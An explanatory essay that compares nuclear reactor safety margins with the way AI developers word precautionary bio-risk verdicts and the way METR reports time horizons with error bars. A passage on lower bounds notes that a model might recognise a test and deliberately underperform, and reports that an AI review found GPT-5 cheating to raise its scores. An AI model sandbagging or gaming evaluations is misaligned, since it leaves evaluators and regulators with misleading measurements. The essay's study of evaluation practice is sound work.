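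The EPA asks for both a typical exposure estimate and a high-end one, which should lie above the 90th percentile of the people exposed. At contaminated waste sites, it combines cautious values for some factors with average values for others, which limits how much the caution compounds. A presidential order of May 2025 goes further in this direction, directing agencies to rely on highly unlikely, overly precautionary assumptions only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise relevant.

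### Calculating a reactor accident in 1974

A reactor produces heat even after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps must refill the reactor before the metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, get too hot. Since 1974, a federal rule has limited the calculated temperature of the cladding to 2,200 °F, or about 1,200 °C. Nobody can test this by breaking a main pipe in a working power plant, so compliance depends on the owner's calculation. Appendix K to the rule set out how to do that calculation.

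Many of its instructions remain in eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. The owner must assume that the reactor was running at 1.02 times its licensed power and that decaying fission products give off 1.2 times as much heat as a 1971 draft standard predicted. Together, these assumptions raise the calculated decay heat by about 22%. The breaks considered must include the largest pipe snapping in two instantly. The owner must also assume that the most damaging single equipment failure disables part of the emergency system.

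Other instructions concern the physics. For one common type of reactor, the owner must assume that emergency water injected early in the accident is lost, because escaping steam may carry it away. Once part of a fuel rod has dried out, the owner can't assume that the most efficient form of boiling resumes there during that early phase, even if the calculated conditions seem to justify it. According to an NRC paper, there are about 40 required or acceptable features of this kind.

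### What changed in 1988

The NRC and others spent the following years testing these assumptions. Researchers could stage the accident at the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, a small working reactor in Idaho. Linebarger, of the contractor EG&G Idaho, reported that in two early tests water rewetted the rods across the whole core and kept them cooler than the models had predicted. The same would probably happen in a large plant, so the standard calculations were "more conservative than previously thought". In a later test the emergency water came on late, but the cladding peaked at only about 1,480 °F.

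Tests on a small reactor can't prove how a large one will behave. The NRC relied on a much wider body of research, collected in its *Compendium of ECCS research for realistic LOCA analysis*, and on the first full-scale test of how much emergency water reaches the core. That test showed more margin than smaller-scale tests had suggested.

Owners had some freedom to use such findings before the rule changed, because in 1983 the NRC began to let them use statistics to justify dropping cautious assumptions that Appendix K didn't require. The 1988 amendment (Federal Register, 1988) let them replace the Appendix K assumptions themselves with a best estimate. The NRC argued that the old method restricted some plants unnecessarily. Running a plant at 5% more power would save between $18 million and $127 million in replacement energy over time. The NRC also thought that excess caution about one accident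 could make another more likely. Owners with more freedom in arranging the fuel could reduce the radiation that reaches the reactor vessel's wall, which makes the vessel less likely to crack if it cools suddenly.

In return, the NRC required an owner who chose the new method to

- show that the model describes the accident realistically and compare it with experimental data
- identify the uncertainties in the method and its inputs, and estimate the uncertainty of the result
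- show "a high level of probability" that the plant would stay within the limits, for which the NRC accepted the 95th percentile
- state any simplifying assumptions, so that the NRC could judge them

Suppose an owner's best estimate is 1,600 °F and the 95th percentile is 1,950 °F. The regulator can see a 350-degree allowance for uncertainty and another 250 degrees before the 2,200 °F limit. Using the 95th percentile also avoids compounding the allowances on each input, if the owner varies all the inputs together instead of setting each one at a pessimistic value.

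The NRC's rules for reporting mistakes are especially relevant to padding because they also cover errors that overstate danger. Several companies asked to report significant errors only if they had made the plant look safer than it was. The NRC refused, because a major error in either direction raises doubts about the model as a whole. Owners have 30 days to report errors that change the calculated temperature by more than 50 °F. Opposite errors are added together, so if one correction raises the temperature by 40 degrees and another lowers it by 35, the total is 75 and the owner has to report it. The NRC evidently saw an overstated danger as a sign that the engineers might not understand their own calculation.

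A large margin can also hide a mistake. Research had shown that the Dougall–Rohsenow heat transfer formula sometimes overstated cooling. The NRC let owners who already used it continue, because their calculations were still very cautious overall. Once other changes lowered the calculated temperature by 50 °F or more, they had to stop using the formula wherever it overstated cooling. This exception was reasonable only because the NRC had run its own best-estimate programs and knew roughly how much margin the owners had. A regulator without such programs could not have told whether the caution in one part of the model outweighed the error in another.

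One critic called the change illegal, arguing that it rested only on cost savings and that large margins did no harm. The NRC replied that the Appendix K margins had "served the public well in 1974", when nobody knew how the cooling would perform, but that safety factors should shrink as uncertainty does. Most of the supporters came from the nuclear industry, which stood to save money. The NRC conceded that some emergency cooling systems might become less capable, but judged the effect on public risk to be small because large pipe breaks are so unlikely.

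### Public and private margins

eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* still lets owners use the older Appendix K method instead of the best-estimate one. A regulator can trust both kinds of calculation because either the rules specify how much caution to add or the owner has to estimate it. Appendix K's factor of 1.2 for decay heat makes results pessimistic, but every owner using the method applies it, and anyone can remove it and rerun the calculation.

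A margin that a firm chooses itself and doesn't disclose is padding. Two plants might both report 1,950 °F when one has added 50 degrees to its best estimate and the other 400, so the regulator can't compare them. A firm can also change its margin from year to year, so the regulator has no steady bias to correct for.

Public margins are also easier to correct. Appendix K states that its factor of 1.02 allows for instruments misreading the reactor's power. When better instruments became available, the NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) amended the rule to let owners use a smaller factor if they show that it covers the remaining error. A private margin has no stated reason to check against new evidence.

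Publishing conservative rules is not enough if nobody can work out their combined effect. The EPA issued guidelines for its cancer estimates in 1986, yet Nichols and Zeckhauser found that its senior officials rarely saw a best estimate or a range. The officials knew that the figures overstated risk but not by how much, because the same rules could exaggerate one chemical's risk twofold and another's tenfold. The reactor rules avoided this problem from 1988 by requiring owners who stopped using the Appendix K methods to estimate the uncertainty in their calculations. Owners could do this partly because engineers can heat a fuel rod and measure its temperature, whereas toxicologists can't observe a risk of 1 in a million.

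AI evaluators are closer to the toxicologists, because they can measure a model's score but have no equivalent of a test reactor to show how much harm it would do. AI disclosure rules also leave most assumptions to the developer, so its margins are private unless it chooses to state them. Like the NRC, an AI regulator could still ask developers for the best estimate and the allowance separately, and require them to report errors in both directions. It would need enough expertise to check the answers. The NRC had been doing its own calculations for about twenty years when it made the change.

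The NRC's 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let owners change some calculation methods without prior review if they adopt an acceptable programme for testing their models and quantifying uncertainty. The NRC says the package removes "unnecessary conservatism". The proposal follows a May 2025 presidential order to speed up licensing. Hale (2026) reports in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that the first major reactor rule completed under that order came in October and covered a different subject, the use of test data from government reactor projects.

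If the NRC adopts the proposal, companies will take over more of the regulator's judgements about uncertainty. The margins would remain visible as long as companies had to record them and the NRC inspected the records.

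## Safeguards switched on because a threshold could not be ruled out

The NRC asked reactor owners for a best estimate and a separate allowance for uncertainty. In May 2025, Anthropic put extra safeguards on its new model Claude Opus 4. OpenAI did the same in July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run software for its user. Both companies said they were being cautious, but neither published a best estimate of the danger.

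### What Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4

At the time, Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the baseline. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For ASL-3, Anthropic announced extra measures, including AI classifiers that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of weapons-related material, and more than 100 controls against theft of the model.

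Anthropic called its activation of AI Safety Level 3 protections for Opus 4 a "precautionary and provisional action" because it could not clearly rule out the risk (quoted in Ho and Berg, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, 2025). According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had planned the activation before it had the results. After launching its previous model, it decided that its next top model would get stronger protections whether or not it had shown that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready early and to start fixing flaws in the protections. The activation alone is therefore weak evidence of what Opus 4 could do, and a regulator would have to look at the tests.

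In the system card for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, which can show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, from rule-in tests, which can show that it has crossed the threshold. Rule-in tests are much harder to run and typically involve a trial with people. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, so a high score left Anthropic with less evidence that the model was safe but did not prove that it was dangerous.

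In the most realistic test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The table compares the main results for Opus 4 with those for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model in the same release.

| Test | Line Anthropic set | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
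|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to internet only | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
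| Four public tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on three |

Opus 4 stayed within the acceptable range in the planning trial, but Anthropic thought the result was too close to the limit to rule out the threshold. On the weapons questions, it did slightly worse than the previous model. Deloitte's specialists questioned the models for three days and saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many people.

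Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 on evidence that was also mixed. Both of its virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule called for additional evaluation, and it beat the experts on the questions with images. The planning trial and Deloitte's opinion supported clearing it. The card doesn't show how Anthropic weighed these results against each other.

### OpenAI's reasoning about ChatGPT agent

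ChatGPT Agent was the first model OpenAI classified as High for biological risk, as OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak noted in a comment reproduced in *GPT Agent is standing by*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of High.

ChatGPT agent's test results were unremarkable compared with those of earlier models. It scored no higher than its predecessors on virology troubleshooting, although even the much older GPT-4o beat the human average of 40%. It was the best model yet at spotting errors in laboratory protocols but scored below the 42% median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On questions about practical know-how, every model beat the 80th-percentile scientist's score of 63%, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

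Outside testers found a clearer difference. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, picked ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. Seven other specialists tried the model for three to five hours each. They thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement. Some of its mistakes could have set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

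Most of these comparisons were with experts, although OpenAI's threshold concerns novices. Trials with novices were rare. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a table of seven companies from the same month, lists one such trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, although Meta had run one on an earlier model.

OpenAI based its verdict on the trend. Its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and it argued that a series of small improvements could take a model past the threshold even if none looked important alone. This is a sensible precaution for a company that compares each model mainly with the one before. But OpenAI didn't say what score would have counted as High, so readers can't tell why it drew the line between o3 and ChatGPT agent rather than one model earlier or later.

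### What a regulator could infer

A developer could say it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold whether the chance is 5% or 80%. The phrase only shows that the probability is above the level the developer would treat as ruling it out, and neither company published that level.

How likely a model is to have a dangerous ability still matters after the safeguards are on, because they don't stop everything. Suppose that misuse of a model with the ability would cause $10 billion of expected harm without safeguards, and that the safeguards prevent 90% of it. The remaining expected harm is $50 million if the chance that the model has the ability is 5%, and $800 million if it is 80%. A further measure that cost $200 million and removed the remaining risk would be worthwhile only in the second case.

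A regulator might try to estimate a probability from the planning trial. Anthropic reports average scores of 25% ± 13% with only the internet, 63% ± 13% with Opus 4 and 42% ± 11% with Sonnet 4. Its description of the trial doesn't explain the ± figures, which could be the spread among participants or the uncertainty of each average. The table shows the rough chance that the true advantage was more than 2.8-fold, assuming nine people in each group and approximately normal errors in the logarithm of each average.

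| Meaning of the ± figure | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread among participants | About 30% | Under 1% |
| Uncertainty of each average | About 40% | About 20% |

On the second reading, the model that Anthropic cleared had about a one-in-five chance of being over the threshold. These figures cover only random variation in one written exercise. Anthropic was also unsure how closely the exercise reflected real attacks. It said its best estimates of this came from a probabilistic model, so it evidently had some, but the card doesn't give them.

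The wording could also mislead. The system card lists the ASL-3 safeguards as "required" for Opus 4, whereas the activation report describes them as a precaution that might turn out to be unnecessary. Both descriptions can be true, because Anthropic's policy required the higher level unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. But an official who saw only the word "required" might well conclude that Anthropic had found the model dangerous. One reader commenting on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about how the company distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it merely treated that way.

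Anthropic did not publish some thresholds and results because it considered them too sensitive, but it gave its complete assessment to its outside testing partners. Officials at a government institute among those partners therefore knew more than the public, and the published phrase would matter less to them than the evidence behind it.

### Why act before the evidence is in

Missing a real danger would probably do far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard. Anthropic expected its classifiers to moderately increase computing costs and to block some legitimate questions. It can remove an unnecessary classifier later, but strengthening security after months of further tests might be too late, because it can't retrieve a stolen model.

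The tests that could rule out a threshold are slow, and they take longest when a model is near it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot study in which eight people did basic laboratory work, some with Claude's help and some with only the internet. Claude made no detectable difference, but both groups did surprisingly well. Eight people are far too few to settle the matter, and the internet-only group's good results weaken the argument that beginners would fail for lack of hands-on skill. Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger study. Without the option of a provisional verdict, the company would have had to delay the model until such evidence arrived or release it with weaker protection.

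Both companies also told readers that their verdicts were precautionary, so readers could distinguish them from findings. In a social media post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI's Barak wrote that releasing ChatGPT agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though he couldn't be certain that it could enable a novice to cause severe harm. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to classify the model as High without definitive evidence and called it a best practice for the industry. This suggests that open caution can earn a developer goodwill among specialists. But NTI was endorsing the decision, and a regulator who agreed with it might still not know how much weight to give the test results.

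A company that issues a provisional verdict should also have some prospect of reaching a final one. If it never resolves such verdicts, readers will eventually stop treating the label "provisional" as informative. Anthropic said that it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might return to ASL-2. In September 2025, more than three months later, it still described the protections as a precautionary measure.

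### Do the tests support the verdicts?

Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed eight AI companies' biological tests in June 2025. They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating its ASL-3 safeguards, because the tests didn't show the models were safe either.

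Ho and Berg's argument depends on an asymmetry in the most common kind of test, question sets with automatic marking. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory, but one that answers them well might still be little help, because the questions don't cover physical skill, equipment and the many things that go wrong. By mid-2025, models had beaten the experts on most of the published sets, so these tests could no longer rule out that a model would be useful in a laboratory. Sceptics of the danger say that a beginner's main obstacles are physical. Ho and Berg thought the sceptics might be overstating this, but agreed that answering them would probably take trials in real laboratories.

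Ho and Berg also objected to how little the companies explained. Anthropic didn't say how it chose its thresholds of 2.8 and 5 times. The internet-only group scored 25%, so five times that is 125%, which no model could reach if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores, although publishing it would hardly help an attacker. Keeping the marking scheme secret is easier to defend. Ho and Berg accepted that some details are dangerous to publish, but concluded that outsiders mostly had to take the companies' word, even though a company may gain from testing too little.

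The same gap affects models that a developer declares safe, where it may matter more because no extra safeguards follow. When Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4, it repeatedly noted that the model was weaker than Opus 4. This comparison is reassuring only if Opus 4 was near the threshold, which Anthropic had not established. If Opus 4 was well past it, Sonnet 4 might have been too. A company could easily address this objection by stating in advance which results would change its conclusion.

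Results also depend on elicitation choices that few readers notice. On a set of creative biology questions meant to inform the next threshold up, Opus 4 averaged 45%. When Anthropic counted the best of 30 attempts at each question, the score was 81%. Anthropic considered the average more realistic because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. That reasoning is fair for questions whose answers are hard to check, but the higher figure would be the better guide for tasks where a user can see whether an answer works. Anthropic published both numbers and its reason for choosing one, so readers could judge for themselves.

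The safeguards raise a similar problem. The review *ChatGPT Agent* criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it had the security controls its framework requires for a High model, and said the standard was too vague for outsiders to check. If so, a regulator told that OpenAI treated a model as High can't be sure which safeguards were in place.

### Cautious decisions and cautious estimates

A ship's captain who expects a calm crossing still carries enough lifeboats for everyone. Carrying them is a cautious decision that doesn't require him to forecast a sinking. If he told his passengers that the ship would probably sink, his prediction would be biased and they would be no safer.

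"Conservative" can also mean two opposite things about a prediction. A conservative scientist doesn't claim an effect without strong evidence, which tends to keep estimates of an unproven danger low, while a conservative safety engineer assumes the worst, which pushes them up. OpenAI was conservative in both senses when it said that it had no "definitive evidence" of danger from ChatGPT agent and so took a "precautionary approach", but neither phrase is an estimate of the danger.

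A developer could avoid the ambiguity by reporting its estimate and its decision rule separately. For example, it might write: "We think there is a 15% chance that this model meets the threshold. Our specialists' answers ranged from 3% to 40%. We apply the stronger safeguards whenever our estimate is above 2%." The developer would be just as cautious, but readers would learn both its estimate and its safety margin. A regulator with a different tolerance for risk could keep the estimate and replace the 2% with its own figure.

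Developers have reasons to hesitate before publishing a probability. An estimate based on so little evidence may look more exact than it is, and a journalist may report the 15% without the range. Specialists may also not agree on a number. Anthropic admits that the size of the biological risk, and even the company's ability to estimate it, is "a source of healthy debate" among its staff. But a regulator would learn something from knowing whether specialists all say 10% or are split between 1% and 60%. A developer could also pad the number, but it would at least have stated something that later evidence might contradict.

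### How the companies word such verdicts in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 reports use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic wrote of Claude Mythos 5 that "we treat the model as having" CB-1 capabilities. According to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model for such weapons. Anthropic judged that the later Mythos 5.1 does have CB-1 capabilities, which is a firmer statement than any it made about Opus 4 in 2025.

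The doubt now concerns the higher threshold, CB-2. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it. A regulator learns more from these phrases than from a bare "not crossed", and the first also shows that the judgment has become less clear. But nobody outside the company can tell which phrase expresses more doubt, or whether either means a 10% or a 40% chance that the model has crossed the threshold.

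MCNAIR's outside review, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that the determination rests mostly on tests run by people, in which the model failed to supply good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Another outside commentary, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, observes that Anthropic added protections against the more serious danger in Mythos 5 although it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. The commentary proposes adding warning levels between the thresholds. These would give regulators finer-grained information, though a published probability would do the same more simply.

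OpenAI has mostly kept this wording. In August 2025, it repeated the sentence about definitive evidence almost word for word for GPT-5. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it is "treating" three new models as High in biology and in cybersecurity, but that none of them "reach" High in AI self-improvement. "Treating" describes a decision and "reach" a finding, so readers learn that OpenAI believes the models fall short of High in self-improvement, but not whether it believes they reach it in biology or cybersecurity. According to Notebookcheck, the later GPT-6 Astra also has a High rating in biology and chemistry.

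Astra's cybersecurity rating is the clearest case of a provisional verdict that became final. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It kept testing the model but paused internal work on it that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold.

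The question took only 25 days to settle because testers can observe this ability directly. They gave Astra well-protected software, and it found unknown flaws and showed they could be exploited. No one can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, which helps explain why Anthropic was still calling its Opus 4 decision precautionary months later.

With enough cases like Astra, regulators could eventually estimate how often a danger that a developer "cannot rule out" turns out to be real. If a developer used the phrase for twenty models and later testing confirmed the danger in twelve, a regulator could read it as a probability of roughly 60%, at least for that developer and that kind of risk. One confirmed case is far too few, and developers would have to publish the cases in which the danger turned out to be absent as readily as OpenAI published this one.

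## METR's time horizons and their error bars

METR, a non-profit that sells no models, publishes numbers with error bars, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI published verdicts on biological risk without a probability. METR's best-known number is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. Length is measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Journalists and AI researchers frequently cite the time horizon, often without the error bars.

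### From timed tasks to a curve

METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR lacked valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

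The AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 0.8, or h / 4^(1/β).

METR estimated a 50% time horizon (h) of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its published results imply a slope (β) of about 0.6. With these values, the curve predicts that the model will succeed on 82% of one-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is only about 70 minutes.

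A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, which is usually much less. The figure applies only to tasks like METR's. When METR measured how well models operate a computer by looking at the screen, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

### What the interval covers

METR's confidence interval shows how much the estimated time horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite. METR repeatedly builds a new suite by drawing at random from its groups of similar tasks, then drawing tasks within each group and attempts within each task, allowing repeats. It refits the curve to each new suite and records the horizon. The middle 95% of these horizons form the interval.

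METR reported a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa of METR, one of the method's main authors, wrote in January 2026 that he had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Soon after joining METR, Cotra (2026) reported a wider interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

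A few tasks can change the estimated time horizon substantially. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, and excluding them would lower Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. The model did unusually well on a few of the published tasks, which involved AI research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

METR calculates the interval as if the human times were exact and the curve had the right shape. In a research note, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are therefore likely to include many whose lengths were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

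Passing more short tasks can also lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR recalculated the result for Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper.

METR publishes enough data for outsiders to test these choices. Nguyen and Fithian let the curve bend and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Their estimates for some older models fell outside METR's 95% intervals, although METR had found that reasonable alternatives generally gave estimates inside them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

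| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon | Covered by METR's interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 | Yes |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | No |
| Random errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but possibly 0% to 60% | No |
| Ignoring people's failed attempts | 28% to 47% higher if METR counted them | No |
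| Weak elicitation | Higher by an unknown amount | No |

### "At least 16 hours"

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and reported a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a notice to its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

"At least 16" is compatible with an interval that starts at 8.5 because the two describe different problems. The interval covers chance variation in tasks and attempts. The estimate includes "at least" because the suite has too few hard tasks to show how much more the model could do.

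Someone who repeats the result as "16 hours" leaves out both warnings. Suppose a regulator wants stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, and will act if the probability of that is at least 5%. If we treat the interval as a probability distribution, with half a bell curve on a logarithmic scale on each side of 16 hours, the chance that the horizon exceeds 40 hours is about 7%. The regulator should act, but from "16 hours" alone would think the model was far below the threshold. The same calculation also gives a 7% chance that the horizon is below 10 hours.

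Even that 7% is uncertain, because METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours and anything above that comes from extending the curve past the data. The upper limit for Mythos was lower than the 66 hours for Opus 4.6, although Mythos had the longer estimated horizon, which suggests that the data do little to constrain the top of the range. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because models tend to find the same tasks hard, so the overlap between the two intervals doesn't mean there is a good chance that Mythos is the weaker model.

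Vocolife's *Claude Mythos*, a short news summary, correctly reported that the model succeeded half the time on tasks of over 16 hours and had exceeded the limits of METR's tools. But it gave no interval and added that Mythos could "reliably" handle very challenging work. It also put Opus 4.6 at 5 to 6 hours, whereas METR estimated 12 hours, with an interval whose lower end is near 5 to 6. This made the improvement look roughly threefold, although METR's estimate for Mythos is a third higher than its estimate for Opus 4.6.

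More specialised outlets also simplify the result. The introduction to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives the horizon of Opus 4.5 as "4 hours and 50 minutes" without an interval, although the episode is about what such numbers mean. Coast FM's British report, *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), describes the lengthening of tasks as AI "getting twice as good" every seven months. Cotra, by contrast, gave the interval for Opus 4.6 and warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

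In the experiments on public trust, numerical ranges reduced trust only slightly, so these writers would probably have lost little trust by including one. They may have found a single number easier to put in a headline.

### Half the time or four times in five

The choice of success rate can change a reader's impression more than the error bars do. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), an online discussion of METR's results for GPT-5, gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. One reader took the shorter figure as strong evidence against a scenario that projected four hours by the end of 2025.

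| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | About 70 minutes |

From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold and the 80% horizon less than threefold. The comparison is rough because METR changed its task suite and corrected its curve-fitting in between. Some of the widening gap also comes from the way METR fits the curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent check on the 50% one.

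The success rate a regulator needs to know about depends partly on whether an attacker can tell which attempts worked. This also matters for Opus 4's best-of-30 score in biology. If the attacker can't tell, the model may need to succeed at least 98% of the time. If the attacker can, a model that succeeds 50% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

Real attempts at the same task aren't independent, however. On tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task had a 50% chance of success, allowing five attempts per task would raise the overall chance of at least one success from 50% to only about 66%. Neither headline figure shows this, so a regulator worried about repeated attacks would want the results for individual tasks.

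A developer could quote whichever figure suited it, such as the 80% horizon to a regulator and the 50% horizon to customers, without stating anything false. METR publishes both, so selective quotation is easy to spot. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take roughly 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost none of them faulty.

### When a score is a lower bound

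Weak elicitation is one reason evaluators describe their results as lower bounds. METR tries to limit it by first working with a small set of practice tasks. It chooses the software that gives the model its tools, fixes failures unrelated to ability, and later checks whether the model had enough computing budget. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. An outsider with more time or better tools might still get better performance from the same model.

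Saturation is a separate problem. Once a model passes nearly every task, better elicitation can hardly raise its score, and the evaluator can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. In January 2026, weeks before Opus 4.6 came out, METR acknowledged that even its newly enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using another AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that such underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the measurements could be misleading. The AI review found many cases in which the model cheated to get a better score. METR now has people check suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary. Counting a cheat as a failure may understate the ability of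 a model that could have solved the task honestly.

Other errors can make a score too high. METR's errors in task length probably inflate the horizons of the best models, and tidy test tasks may be easier for AI than ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons extrapolated from other benchmarks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR didn't measure those horizons itself. But a score that is a lower bound on what a model can do in METR's tests may greatly overstate what it does in an office.

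An evaluator who thinks a score is too low can say so openly or quietly raise it. Suppose the evaluator measures a time horizon of 10 hours and expects better elicitation to add 50%. It could report "10 hours measured, probably 15 with better elicitation", or just "15 hours". A regulator who sees only the second report, and knows that tests tend to understate ability, might add another 50% and act on 22.5 hours. The first report would prevent this double correction.

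METR's "at least" and its warning about results above 16 hours are openly stated allowances, but METR doesn't say how large either one is. In March 2026, it corrected an error in its curve-fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and it explained the mistake and its effects. A regulator has some reason to trust an evaluator that announces corrections that make its results less dramatic.

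METR is less exact about its dealings with AI companies, which give it access to their models. It admitted in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses AI use inside four developers, that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". Companies could also withdraw from the assessment without anyone announcing it. METR stood by its conclusions. Readers at least know that it held back, but they can't tell how much a blunter report would have differed.

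### The November 2026 figures

By the autumn, METR had built harder tasks. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method.

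Applying the new growth rate to the "16 hours" from March would have given about 75 hours by November. The measured figure was 27 hours, but METR had changed the tasks, so the shortfall doesn't show that progress slowed. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra had guessed that horizons on METR's kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, but doubted that her colleagues could build tasks to measure them.

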